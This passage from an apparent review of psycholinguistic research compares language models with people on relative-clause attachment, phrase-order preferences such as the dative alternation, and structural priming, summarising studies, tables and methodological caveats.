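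The Japanese and Korean columns are the least reliable part of the table. Five models each answered 128 sentences, giving 640 answers per language. Lee and colleagues discarded 370 of the Japanese answers and 344 of the Korean ones, mostly because the model had misidentified the relative clause, which neither language marks with a word like "who". The remaining answers come from the sentences that were easiest for each model to analyse, and its choices there may not be typical. Claude 3 Opus also supplied a larger share of these answers than the other models, because it identified the clause far more often.

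Some models answered in English, and Llama 3 did so for nearly all the Korean sentences. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models translated the sentences into English internally and then attached the clauses as English speakers would. This would explain the Korean result, but the Japanese answers also contained English and show no such bias. The researchers suggest this is because models have seen less Korean text than Japanese. Neither language has a directly comparable human result, because the studies of Japanese and Korean speakers used different sentences from those given to the models.

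### Which answer comes first

The same team ran a more controlled test with newer models in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 96 sets of new sentences in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B chose between two numbered answers. Only seven of 15,552 answers were unusable.

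Here the models mostly attached low in every language. The main exception was Llama, which leaned slightly high in Russian and Spanish. This time the researchers followed the older studies and classified Spanish speakers as attaching high, so they counted low answers in Spanish as failures. They had counted them as successes in their other paper.

The order of the two options also affected the answers. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the models chose the high noun more often when it was the second option in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language. Claude in Spanish, for example, chose it 15% of the time when it came first and 38% when it came second. Llama in Korean, one of the two exceptions, went from 55% with the high noun first to 23% with it second. Lee and colleagues still describe the models as generally consistent across orders, because most rates stayed below one half. But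 a difference of 20 or 30 points from the order of the options is as large as many of the differences between languages, so a rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of a model's preference.

### Knowledge of the world

People also use what they know about the world to decide which noun a relative clause describes. In "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard", the beard suggests that the clause describes the son, the high noun. In "the daughter of the man who had a beard", it suggests the man, the low noun. Lee and colleagues included both kinds of cue and gave the English sentences to 65 American participants as well as to the models. The table shows the percentage of high-attachment answers.

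| | Cue favours low | No cue | Cue favours high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 26.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 15.4 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 19.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 15.7 | 57.5 |

Without a cue, people and models both tended to attach the relative clause to the low noun, the models slightly more often. The cues shifted attachment by 53 points in people and Llama, and by about 72 in Claude and GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models apply world knowledge rigidly while people are flexible, and they point out that some participants took the woman to be the one with the beard. Their figures support this only in part. The models almost always followed the cue when it favoured the low noun, but when it favoured the high noun they still chose the low one between a quarter and two fifths of the time, much as people did.

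*Missing the cues*, another study of English, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the use of cues. It tested eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families, which strongly preferred low attachment and were largely insensitive to cues about age or gender. The two studies tested overlapping families of models, so the disagreement probably comes from the sentences or the prompts.

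The cues in these sentences are strong, since one reading is close to absurd. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested subtler cues in Turkish, where the relative clause also comes before both nouns. One sentence means "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences, half favouring the high noun and half the low one, and checked these biases with separate plausibility ratings.

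Karakaş tested 102 Turkish speakers and kept 86 after removing those who answered unusually fast or slowly. Participants read each sentence and quickly answered a "who" question. They chose high attachment 26.3% of the time when plausibility favoured the low noun and 65.2% when it favoured the high noun, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. The more the plausibility ratings favoured the high noun in a sentence, the more often people chose it (rank correlation of 0.85).

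For the models, Karakaş used probabilities instead of questions. Each sentence x had two short continuations, one that fits high attachment and one that fits low. The score s of a continuation is the average log-probability of its tokens:

Δ = s(high continuation | x) − s(low continuation | x)

If Δ was positive, the sentence counted as high attachment for that model.

| | Plausibility favours low | Plausibility favours high | Shift |
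|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B, Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B (20 sentences only) | 90% | 70% | −20 |

None of the three models shifted its attachment preference with plausibility as people did, and Qwen3, the strongest, shifted in the opposite direction. The sample is small, though. With 20 sentences per condition, one sentence changes the result by 5 percentage points, or by 10 for Qwen3, which Karakaş tested on only half the items. A shift as large as the human one, from about 5 sentences out of 20 to 13, would just reach statistical significance in the test Karakaş used. Half that shift would not, so the results can't rule out that the two smaller models use plausibility weakly. For Qwen3, Karakaş also compared the size of Δ, which uses more of the data than a yes-or-no count. The preference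 for high attachment was reliably stronger in the sentences where plausibility favoured the low noun, so chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen3's result.

Counting only the sign of Δ hides graded preferences. The human figure of 26.3% averages over many people, some of whom chose the high noun in a sentence where others chose the low one. A model gives one answer per sentence, and that answer changes only if Δ crosses zero. Karakaş acknowledges that the tasks also differ, because people answered a question and the models did not. Qwen3 is instruction-tuned, and tuning can distort the probabilities of ordinary sentences, so asking it the same "who" question might have given a different result.

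Large numbers of test sentences are easier to produce in English. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) describes 10,880 sets of sentences, each with ambiguous, high-attachment and low-attachment versions, which the researchers used to study the internal activity of models. They treated low attachment as the normal case because English speakers prefer it. For Turkish, Karakaş could not run several stronger models, and the newest model in any of these attachment studies is the July 2025 version of Qwen3. No one has yet tested whether language models from 2026 decide who is fleeing, the fashion model or the bodyguard, as Turkish speakers do.

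## Do models order phrases the way speakers do?

A reader has to choose between two structures when a relative clause is ambiguous, and speakers and writers make a similar choice whenever their language allows two orders for the same content. English word order is fairly strict, but the phrases after the verb can often change places. A pair of such orders is called an alternation. Researchers measure a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences.

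### Four alternations in English

| Alternation | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun-phrase shift | I met the tall man selling water to marathon runners at the park | I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners |
| Particle placement | She looked up her question | She looked her question up |
| Dative alternation | He sent her a gift | He sent a gift to her |
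| Order of two prepositional phrases | I went to the mall with my sister | I went with my sister to the mall |

In all four constructions, the longer phrase (linguists say the heavier one) tends to come later. "I met at the park the man" sounds wrong, but "I met at the park the man who was selling water to marathon runners" is acceptable. Speakers also tend to put phrases about people and phrases about things already under discussion early, and some verbs favour one order regardless.

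The leading explanation is that people prefer short distances between grammatically linked words. A verb is linked to the main word of each phrase that depends on it. In "announced a new book from a famous author on Thursday", "book" is 3 words after the verb and "on" is 8 words after it, for a total of 11. In "announced on Thursday a new book from a famous author", the distances are 5 and 1, for a total of 6. For "announced a book on Thursday" and "announced on Thursday a book", both totals are 5, so this preference gives speakers no reason to leave the usual order.

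Short distances between linked words should help because speakers and listeners have to keep one word in memory until the other arrives. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sentences in real texts have shorter distances than random reorderings of them, and that people who learn an invented language in the laboratory reshape it towards shorter distances.

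A rival explanation is that speakers begin with whatever is easiest to produce, which also puts short phrases first. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in English, but they make different predictions for languages with the verb at the end. The distance account predicts that speakers of these languages put long phrases first, because a short phrase placed before a long one would be far from the verb. Japanese speakers do tend to put long phrases first.

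### The first tests, on recurrent networks

Futrell and Levy (2018), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, tested two LSTMs, JRNN and GRNN, and a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. They used three of the alternations in the table, with the genitive alternation ("the movie's title" or "the title of the movie") in place of the one for prepositional phrases. There were 40 items for heavy noun-phrase shift, 32 for particles and 16 each for datives and genitives. The particle ratings came from a separate experiment with 156 usable participants. For the other sentences, they recruited 64 people to give ratings on a 5-point scale and kept the data from 55.

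Futrell and Levy used the crossed design, with word order and phrase length as the two factors, so the higher surprisal of longer sentences cancels out when the conditions are subtracted. Lengthening the noun phrase moved JRNN's preference towards the shifted order by 4.0 bits and GRNN's by 2.0. The simple model's shift of 1.2 bits was not reliable. Even with a long noun phrase, neither the models nor the raters preferred the shifted order overall. Futrell and Levy judged that no model showed the effect as strongly as people did, though bits and points on a rating scale can only be compared roughly. Length had a much larger effect for particles, 16.9 bits in JRNN and 7.8 in GRNN. For datives and genitives, length also shifted the models' preferences in the same direction as people's.

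The models matched people less closely on other properties. Both LSTMs favoured "the woman's house" over "the house of the woman" more strongly when the owner was a living being, as people do. In datives, they tended to put a definite recipient ("the woman" rather than "a woman") earlier, as linguists expect from studies of real usage, but the raters showed no reliable effect.

### A larger test with transformers

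Showing how a preference changes as a phrase grows takes more than two lengths per sentence. Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, built 398,552 sentences from templates, adding modifiers to make the phrases steadily heavier. More than 390,000 of them are datives or pairs of prepositional phrases, because both phrases vary in those sets. The researchers also took 698 sentences from a standard collection of news text. They tested 12 open models, the newest from 2024. The preference score is the log-probability of the basic order minus that of the shifted order, so a positive score means the model prefers the basic order.

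They measured each phrase's weight in words, syllables, tokens and modifiers, and used the ratio between the two phrases, since a phrase is heavy only relative to its neighbour. "With her grandmother" has 3 words and 5 syllables, and "around the decorated entryway garden with the large fountain" has 9 and 17, so the ratios are 3:9 for words and 5:17 for syllables.

In three of the alternations, the score fell as the phrase in the earlier position grew heavier, then levelled off. For heavy noun-phrase shift it levelled off above zero, so the models still leaned towards the basic order, as in the 2018 study. For datives and prepositional phrases it levelled off below zero, so the models came to prefer the shifted order. Results for the news sentences were noisier but showed some of the same trends.

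Syllable count was usually the best predictor of the models' scores, even though models process tokens and have no direct access to syllables. For GPT-2 Medium on heavy noun-phrase shift, the four measures together explained 65% of the variation in scores. Leaving out syllables lowered this to 54%, and leaving out tokens lowered it to 63%. Tur and colleagues suggest that models may have learned something about syllables, or that syllable counts may fit any pattern better because they are finer-grained.

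To compare models with people, the researchers asked 126 native English speakers to judge 500 of the pairs. Each person saw 25 pairs and marked on a 7-point scale which sentence sounded more natural. The researchers dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely. The table shows the rank correlations between people's ratings and the scores of eight of the models.

| Model | Heavy noun phrase | Particle | Dative | Two prepositional phrases |
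|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3 8B, tuned | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

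These correlations are moderate. Tur and colleagues give no noise ceiling, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from inconsistent human ratings. The base model matched people better than its instruction-tuned version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though they had expected the opposite. Size made no consistent difference within the GPT-2 family.

Particle placement was the exception to the general agreement. Its correlations were mostly the lowest, and the preference score fell sharply at first and then partly rose again as the object grew heavier. This is surprising, since in 2018 particles had produced the largest length effect among the constructions tested, which included heavy noun-phrase shift. The result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the basic order as object before particle but illustrates it with "looked up her question", which has the opposite order.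 The paper also gives every correlation without its sign, so a model that systematically disagreed with people would look the same as one that agreed with them.

### Verbs with their own preferences

People accept "Ava told him something" but not "Ava said him something", although the two verbs mean nearly the same. A model has to learn such preferences verb by verb. Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, collected 50,136 judgements on 5,000 dative pairs with 200 verbs. Linguists had classified half the verbs as allowing both orders and half as allowing only the version with "to". The judgements varied continuously, and the two groups overlapped a lot. People even rated the version without "to" better for "forbidden" verbs with a short pronoun recipient ("him") than for "permitted" verbs with a long, indefinite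 recipient.

The average ratings of the 200 verbs were very consistent, with a noise ceiling of 0.95. The best model, GPT-2 Large, reached a rank correlation of 0.73 with them. It also identified the order the speaker had used in 93.5% of 2,206 datives from recorded telephone conversations. An earlier statistical model had reached 92% with 14 hand-annotated properties. But "give" accounts for 42% of the conversational examples, and a model that used only short word sequences reached 80%.

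Larger base models' preferences have since come closer to people's. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares 14 base models with the same human data on 80 verbs, and the correlation rises from 0.61 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.83 for LLaMA-2 70B. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.73 because the paper uses a different kind of correlation and fewer verbs. It also gives the number of human participants as 500, although Hawkins and colleagues recruited 1,011, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

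Guo and colleagues also tested two explanations of how people learn to avoid "donated the library the books" without being corrected. The first is that learners notice that other people always say "donated the books to the library" where the shorter version would have worked. The second is that people resist new uses of any verb they have heard often. They matched 20 verbs that have one dominant competing construction with 20 equally frequent verbs that do not. In LLaMA-2 7B, the unusual construction raised surprisal by 2.36 bits per word for the verbs with a competitor and by 0.91 for the others, which favours the first explanation.

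### Does the extra "to" make the comparison unfair?

Three of the alternations in the first table rearrange the same words, so their summed log-probabilities can be compared directly. In the dative alternation, though, "He sent a gift to her" has one more word than "He sent her a gift", which lowers its probability. Hawkins and colleagues still used sums, as did Tur and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues averaged over words.

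Whether we sum surprisal over a sentence or average it per word can reverse which order a model seems to prefer. Suppose a model gives "Ava gave Tom a book" a total surprisal of 30 bits and "Ava gave a book to Tom" 32 bits (invented figures). The first sentence has the lower total by 2 bits, which makes it four times as probable. But the second has the lower average, 32/6 = 5.3 bits per word compared with 30/5 = 6, because the easily predicted "to" pulls its average down.

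The sum is the right measure of which wording the model is more likely to produce, because it is the logarithm of that probability. The penalty for "to" is then part of the preference. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives another reason to distrust averages. When the researchers averaged over tokens in its tests of verb agreement, two-token singular verbs almost always scored higher than one-token plural verbs, so averaging overcorrected for length. Averaging has worked better for unmatched sentences of very different lengths, where Hu and colleagues found that it helped somewhat to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

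The extra word "to" matters less when measuring the effect of weight. In Futrell and Levy's design, the penalty for "to" appears with short and long phrases alike, so the subtraction removes most of it. A fixed penalty also leaves a rank correlation unchanged, since it shifts every dative pair by the same amount. The models in the 2025 study came to prefer the version with "to" for heavy recipients even though the sum is biased against it.

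### Where the preference comes from

A model could learn to put short phrases first in datives by seeing many datives with that order, or by picking up a general pattern of English and extending it to datives. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, separated these two explanations by training small transformers from scratch on altered text. The original text had about 88 million words. They trained three models on each version and tested them all on the same 2,000 pairs of real and reversed datives.

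They first changed only the datives. In one version of the text, every dative appeared in both orders, so the order did not depend on length. In a second, every dative appeared in the order its writer had not chosen. A third had no datives, and a fourth also left out all other sentences in which a verb has two objects or an object and a prepositional phrase, such as "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall".

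Automatic searches miss some datives. Yao and colleagues read 4,000 sentences that supposedly had no datives and found one, which suggested that about 2,250 remained in the whole text. They added the same number of reversed datives to offset them.

They then reordered the phrases in every sentence of the fourth version by length. In the most extreme reordering, long phrases came first and each phrase ended in its main word, so "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop" became "the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses".

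The table shows how strongly length affected each model's choice of phrase order. A negative number means that the model favored the order in "gave Tom a book" less as the recipient grew longer relative to the gift, as people do.

| Training text | Effect of length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.174 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.081 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | −0.012 (not reliable) |
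| No datives | −0.048 |
| No verbs with two following phrases | −0.056 |
| The same, short phrases first throughout | −0.064 |
| The same, short or long first at random | −0.017 (not reliable) |
| The same, long phrases first throughout | +0.010 (not reliable) |
| The same, long phrases first and main words last | +0.055 |

Models that had seen virtually no datives still had the human preference, at roughly 30% of its normal strength. Training on datives with the opposite order removed the preference but didn't reverse it, so the rest of the text must have favored the human order. When the text was reordered, the preference followed the general order of phrases and finally reversed, which shows that this order is what matters in the rest of the text. Yao and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over sentence length, which could distort a measure of length effects. But they used the same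 formula and test sentences for every model, and the effect was close to zero after random ordering, so the formula can't be producing much of it.

The reordered texts are very unlike English, so a model might lose its preferences just because it learned the text poorly. The researchers therefore checked how well each model predicted the kind of text it was trained on. The models trained on long-first text predicted better than those trained on random order, yet had a weaker short-first preference, so poor learning doesn't explain the pattern.

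They found no general preference for putting living beings first. Individual verbs favoured different orders, some the order in "write me a letter" and others the order in "leave it to me". These preferences were weaker but still present when the training text contained no datives.

Work on noun phrases gives a similar result. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, replaced every phrase that had several modifiers with versions that had one each, then trained models of three sizes on the resulting text. The models still preferred the normal order in 70 to 76% of 150 test pairs. They were most consistent on phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people in comparable experiments with invented languages are most consistent when a word like "these" combines with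 an adjective. How strongly nouns and their modifiers are associated did not explain the models' choices, so the source of this preference remains unclear.

### Languages with freer word order

German marks the role of a noun phrase with case endings, which lets speakers rearrange subjects and objects. They usually put the subject first. According to a corpus figure in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?* (2023), the object comes before the subject in about 14% of clauses that have both.

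Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*, tested German subordinate clauses like "that the soldier writes the officer a letter", whose three noun phrases can appear in any order. They generated 1,800 grammatical sentences and 5,400 ungrammatical ones in which two phrases had the same case, and collected three naturalness ratings for each. When the subject came first, people's ratings separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost perfectly. When the direct object came first and the subject last, the separation score was as low as 0.65 for some sentences, where 0.5 is chance.

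An LSTM and two German transformers also preferred the usual orders. The transformers separated grammatical orders from ungrammatical ones better than people did, because they accepted rare grammatical orders that people barely tolerate. A model can therefore judge grammaticality more accurately than people and still match their preferences less closely. Both transformers were trained to fill in blanks, though, so the result may not apply to models that predict the next word.

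Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses*, took Japanese sentences from the web, shuffled some of their phrases, and asked ten people which order was better. Their models' choices correlated with the majority choice at 0.89 and 0.90, which means agreement on about 95% of pairs if the two answers were equally common. The test was easy, however, because the researchers kept only the 2,600 pairs on which at least nine of the ten people agreed. They also multiplied the probabilities from a model that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, so these are not the scores of an ordinary language model.

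Across 620 verbs, how often the models put the direct object before the indirect object also correlated at 0.88 to 0.91 with how often that order appears in real text. When a model moved the longest phrase from its standard position, it moved the phrase towards the beginning of the sentence about 60% of the time. Japanese speakers also tend to put long phrases before short ones, and a fixed preference for starting with short phrases would not produce this pattern.

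Hindi, which also puts the verb last, fits the distance account less well. *Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (2022) compared real sentences with reordered versions of them. Surprisal from an LSTM that adapted to the preceding text helped predict which version was real. But once the analysis controlled for the other factors, the real sentences had longer distances between linked words than the reordered ones. Hindi writers may care more about connecting a sentence to what came before it than about keeping linked words close together.

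The Japanese models learned from Japanese text, so they can't show whether a network would develop a preference for short distances without such examples. Zhang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on invented languages that mixed short-first and long-first orders, then had the networks use them to communicate in pairs. With a reduced set of meanings, the speaking networks drifted towards putting short phrases first, which shortens distances only in verb-initial languages. They came to favour short distances in both verb-initial and verb-final languages only when the researchers rewarded the listening networks for interpreting each sentence as it unfolded. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier tests in which pretrained transformers had human-like length preferences in English but not in an invented, English-like language.

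## Do models reuse a structure they have just met?

English speakers can say "The woman gave the book to the man", a prepositional dative, or "The woman gave the man the book", a double-object dative. Their choice depends partly on the length of the phrases and the order the verb usually takes, and partly on what they have just heard. The psychologist Kathryn Bock showed the effect of a recently heard sentence in 1986 by presenting people with one before they described an unrelated picture. They were more likely to use a prepositional dative after "A dog brought a bone to a girl" than after "A dog brought a girl a bone". This tendency to repeat a structure is called structural priming. The sentence people are given is the prime, and the one they then produce is the target.

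Researchers look for three findings from human experiments when they test models. First, priming works even if the target has a different verb and different nouns from the prime. Later experiments ruled out shared prepositions, similar meaning and similar rhythm as the cause. Second, priming is stronger when the target repeats the prime's verb, which psychologists call the lexical boost. Third, rarer structures prime more strongly, which is called the inverse frequency effect. "Give" occurs more often in double-object datives than in prepositional ones, so "The doctor gave a book to the judge" changes people's next sentence more than "The doctor gave the judge a book" does.

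### Lingering activation or learning

Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan proposed in 1998 that a structure stays active in memory for a short time after use, which makes it easier to choose again. This activation doesn't depend on which structure the verb usually takes, so the theory doesn't predict that rarer structures prime more.

Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock argued in 2006 that priming is a side effect of learning. In their theory, people predict the structure of what they hear and adjust their expectations more when the error is larger. Suppose a listener gives the double-object dative a probability of 0.8 after "give". The error is then 0.2 after a double-object prime and 0.8 after a prepositional one. The prepositional prime causes the larger adjustment, so the theory predicts the inverse frequency effect. It also predicts that priming will last and build up over many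 sentences.

Priming can survive ten intervening sentences, and it occurs in people with amnesia, who have poor conscious memory for the prime. Both results favour learning as the explanation. The lexical boost disappears after a few sentences, which fits lingering activation better. Both mechanisms could therefore be at work. In *Cross-structure variation in first and second language syntactic priming*, Coumel, Ushioda and Messenger (2026) still describe the question as a matter of debate.

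### Two ways to prime a model

One way to prime a model is to train it a little more on the prime, which changes its weights. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) trained each of 75 LSTMs further on 20 sentences that shared a structure, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 new sentences fell. Surprisal fell more for sentences that were more surprising to begin with, whatever their structure, so the researchers removed this effect with a regression.

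The other way is to put the prime in the text just before the target and leave the weights alone. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, compared the probability of one target after two primes that have the same content but different structures:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

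One of their targets is "The guest threw the lady the pot". The matching prime is "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", and the other prime is "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". Suppose the target has a total surprisal of 50 bits after the matching prime and 52 bits after the other (invented figures). The priming effect is −50 − (−52) = 2 bits, so the target is four times as probable after the matching prime. Because the target is the same in both cases, no regression is needed to control for its length or the rarity of its words.

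The two methods correspond loosely to the two theories. Training on the prime is learning from error, because the update is larger when the model predicted the sentence badly. Putting the prime in the context is closer to lingering activation, because the prime can affect the target only through the model's internal activity while it processes the text. This effect disappears with the context, whereas human priming can last.

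### Does priming survive a change of words?

Sinclair and colleagues used templates to build about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets, covering datives and the choice between active and passive sentences. In the core set they controlled for shared words and related meanings, as in the example above, where prime and target have no word in common. The transformer models they tested still showed priming, which was stronger when prime and target were similar in meaning, when they were close together in the text, and when several primes with the same structure came before the target.

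Results for older networks depend more on the method. LSTMs adapt to a structure through weight updates, but GRNN, the Wikipedia-trained LSTM from the early garden-path tests, showed no sign of priming when Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) put the prime in its context (*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*).

A model that shows priming may only be copying a string. If "to the" has just followed a noun, a network that repeats recent patterns will give "to the" more probability after the next noun, even if it knows nothing about datives. Using different words in primes and targets rules out the simplest form of this explanation. But sentences built from one template still have the same sequence of word classes (article, noun, verb, article, noun and so on), and a model could learn to repeat that sequence without grouping the words into phrases. Sinclair and colleagues define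 structural priming broadly enough to include such sequences. Only their last experiment tested for hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases, and they concluded that the models may also use it.

Prasad and colleagues had better evidence against copying a word order. They compared five kinds of relative clause with sentences that had nearly the same words but no relative clause:

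- "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country"
- "The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the beautiful country"
- "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country"

Training on one kind of relative clause helped the networks more with other kinds than with sentences like the third, even though the kinds differ in word order. This suggests that the networks had some representation of what relative clauses have in common. Shared words may explain part of the effect, however, because several of the relative clauses contain "that" and all the sentences without a relative clause contain "and". Networks trained on more text were also less sensitive to these abstract similarities. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) criticises this kind of test for overestimating how much syntax networks have learned.

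Priming across languages is a stricter test, since a prime and target in different languages share few words. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran the first such experiments on transformers in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They found priming in every comparison within one language and in most comparisons between two languages, which they take as evidence that the languages share grammatical representations inside the model. Copying words can't produce the priming between languages, but copying an order of word classes still could where both languages use the same order.

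### Priming in generated text

All of these studies measured the probability of sentences researchers had written. But people in Bock's experiment produced their own sentences, and a structure can become more likely but still be too unlikely for a model to write. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) therefore had seven base models complete fragments such as "The student sent the…". The models were Phi-2 and two sizes each of Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

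The researchers presented the fragment alone, after a sentence without a dative, or after a dative with unrelated words. In another condition, the fragment began with the last person mentioned in the prime, as in "The princess gave a book to the man. The man gave…". They took one completion for each prompt and trained a classifier to label it as a prepositional dative, a double-object dative or neither. The table shows the percentage of completions with each structure, averaged over the seven models.

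| What came before the fragment | Prepositional dative | Double-object dative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| A sentence without a dative | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| A dative with the other structure | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| A dative with the same structure | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| The same structure, with a repeated noun | 33.3 | 21.2 |

Any dative prime led to more datives of both kinds, so the fairest measure of structural priming is the difference between the third and fourth rows. This difference was positive for both structures in all seven models.

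Pucci and colleagues checked for copying by comparing the length of each completion with that of its prime. A model that merely reproduced the prime's sequence of word classes would write a sentence of the same length, but 74% of the primed prepositional datives and 63% of the primed double-object datives were longer. This control is weak, because a model can copy the whole pattern and then add "after class". The primed completions also shared more words with the prime than the other completions did. For instance, one completion after "The princess gave a book to the man" was "The student sent a book to the teacher".

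The automatic labels are another weakness. The classifier was right on 86 to 90% of the hand-labelled completions, but most of those were not datives. Of the completions it called prepositional datives, only 50 to 72% really were, depending on the model. In the hand-labelled sample, which had 100 completions per condition from each of three models, unrelated primes reliably raised prepositional datives above the level without a prime only in Phi-2 (from 6% to 22%), and they did not reliably raise double-object datives in any model. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the exact percentages in the table are not very reliable.

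Together with the probability studies, these results are good evidence that priming in models persists when the words change, as it does in people. Zhou and colleagues note that priming depends more on plausibility in models than in people. A nonsensical prime such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" primes people about as well as a sensible one.

### Does repeating a word strengthen it?

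Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, asked ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, to complete pairs of sentences. Both models tended to finish the second sentence with the same dative structure as the first, and did so more often when the two sentences had the same verb, an effect called the lexical boost. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, likewise found that priming was stronger when the prime and target shared words.

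In people, however, it matters which word is repeated. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) reports that repeating the verb strengthened priming while repeating the subject noun did not. Earlier experiments had found the same, but in their sentences the verb stood next to the primed structure and the subject didn't. The new experiment reversed the order of verb and subject, and still only repeating the verb strengthened priming. This supports theories that attribute the boost to repeating the head of the phrase, the word that determines its structure.

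The models in Pucci and colleagues' study did respond to a repeated noun. Starting the fragment with a person from the prime raised the share of double-object datives from 9% to 21%, and the increase was reliable in every model. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the repeated noun was the recipient in the prime and the subject of the fragment, whereas the human study repeated a subject. Repeating a person also links the two sentences into a small story, which may strengthen priming in people too. But Pucci and colleagues also cite a direct comparison of people and models, published in 2026, in which models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared small words like "the". Models, like people, show stronger priming when the verb is repeated, but they seem to respond more than people do to repetition of other words.

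### Do rarer structures prime more?

Jumelet and colleagues found an inverse frequency effect in models, meaning that priming was stronger when the prime was more surprising or had a structure that its verb usually avoids. Comparing two priming effects can mislead, though, because a prime can also make later datives more probable whatever their structure. For example, if the effect is 2 bits for double-object datives and 0.5 bits for prepositional ones, the rarer structure might prime more strongly. But both structures might instead prime equally, at 1.25 bits, while the double-object prime makes every later dative 0.75 bits more probable. The double-object effect would then be 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 bits, and the prepositional effect would be 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 bits.

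Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the preference between two versions of the target:

preference = P(prepositional target) / [P(prepositional target) + P(double-object target)]

They used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of primes and targets, and the prime and target in each pair shared no words. They first measured how strongly the model preferred the prepositional structure for each prime verb. If rarer structures prime more, then when a verb favours the prepositional structure, a prepositional prime should have less influence and a double-object prime should have more. In both cases, the preference for a prepositional target should fall as the prime verb's bias towards that structure rises.

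The table shows the slopes for four of the seven models when the recipient was a pronoun ("gave him a book"). A slope of −0.078 means the preference would be 7.8 percentage points lower after a verb that always takes the prepositional structure than after one that never does. An asterisk marks slopes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
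|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, large | +0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama-2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3, base | −0.078* | −0.078* |

All seven models showed ordinary priming, but none of the three sizes of GPT-2 showed a reliable inverse frequency effect. The effect was clearest in the largest of the seven. When the recipient was a full noun ("gave the judge a book"), every interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because datives with pronouns are more common in the training text, so the models have learned more about them.

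Zhou and colleagues also checked that training the smallest GPT-2 on a single prime gave negative slopes, as learning from error should. Psychologists have argued that only such learning can explain the inverse frequency effect, so the team concludes that larger models compute something like an error signal when adapting to context, even though their weights don't change.

The conclusion depends on that premise. A system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability also changes them more after surprising evidence, and some researchers describe adaptation to context in those terms. The slopes show that the models are sensitive to how expected the prime was, but not which kind of computation is responsible. The garden-path results in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* are similar, since most models adapted more when the word that ruled out the first reading was more surprising.

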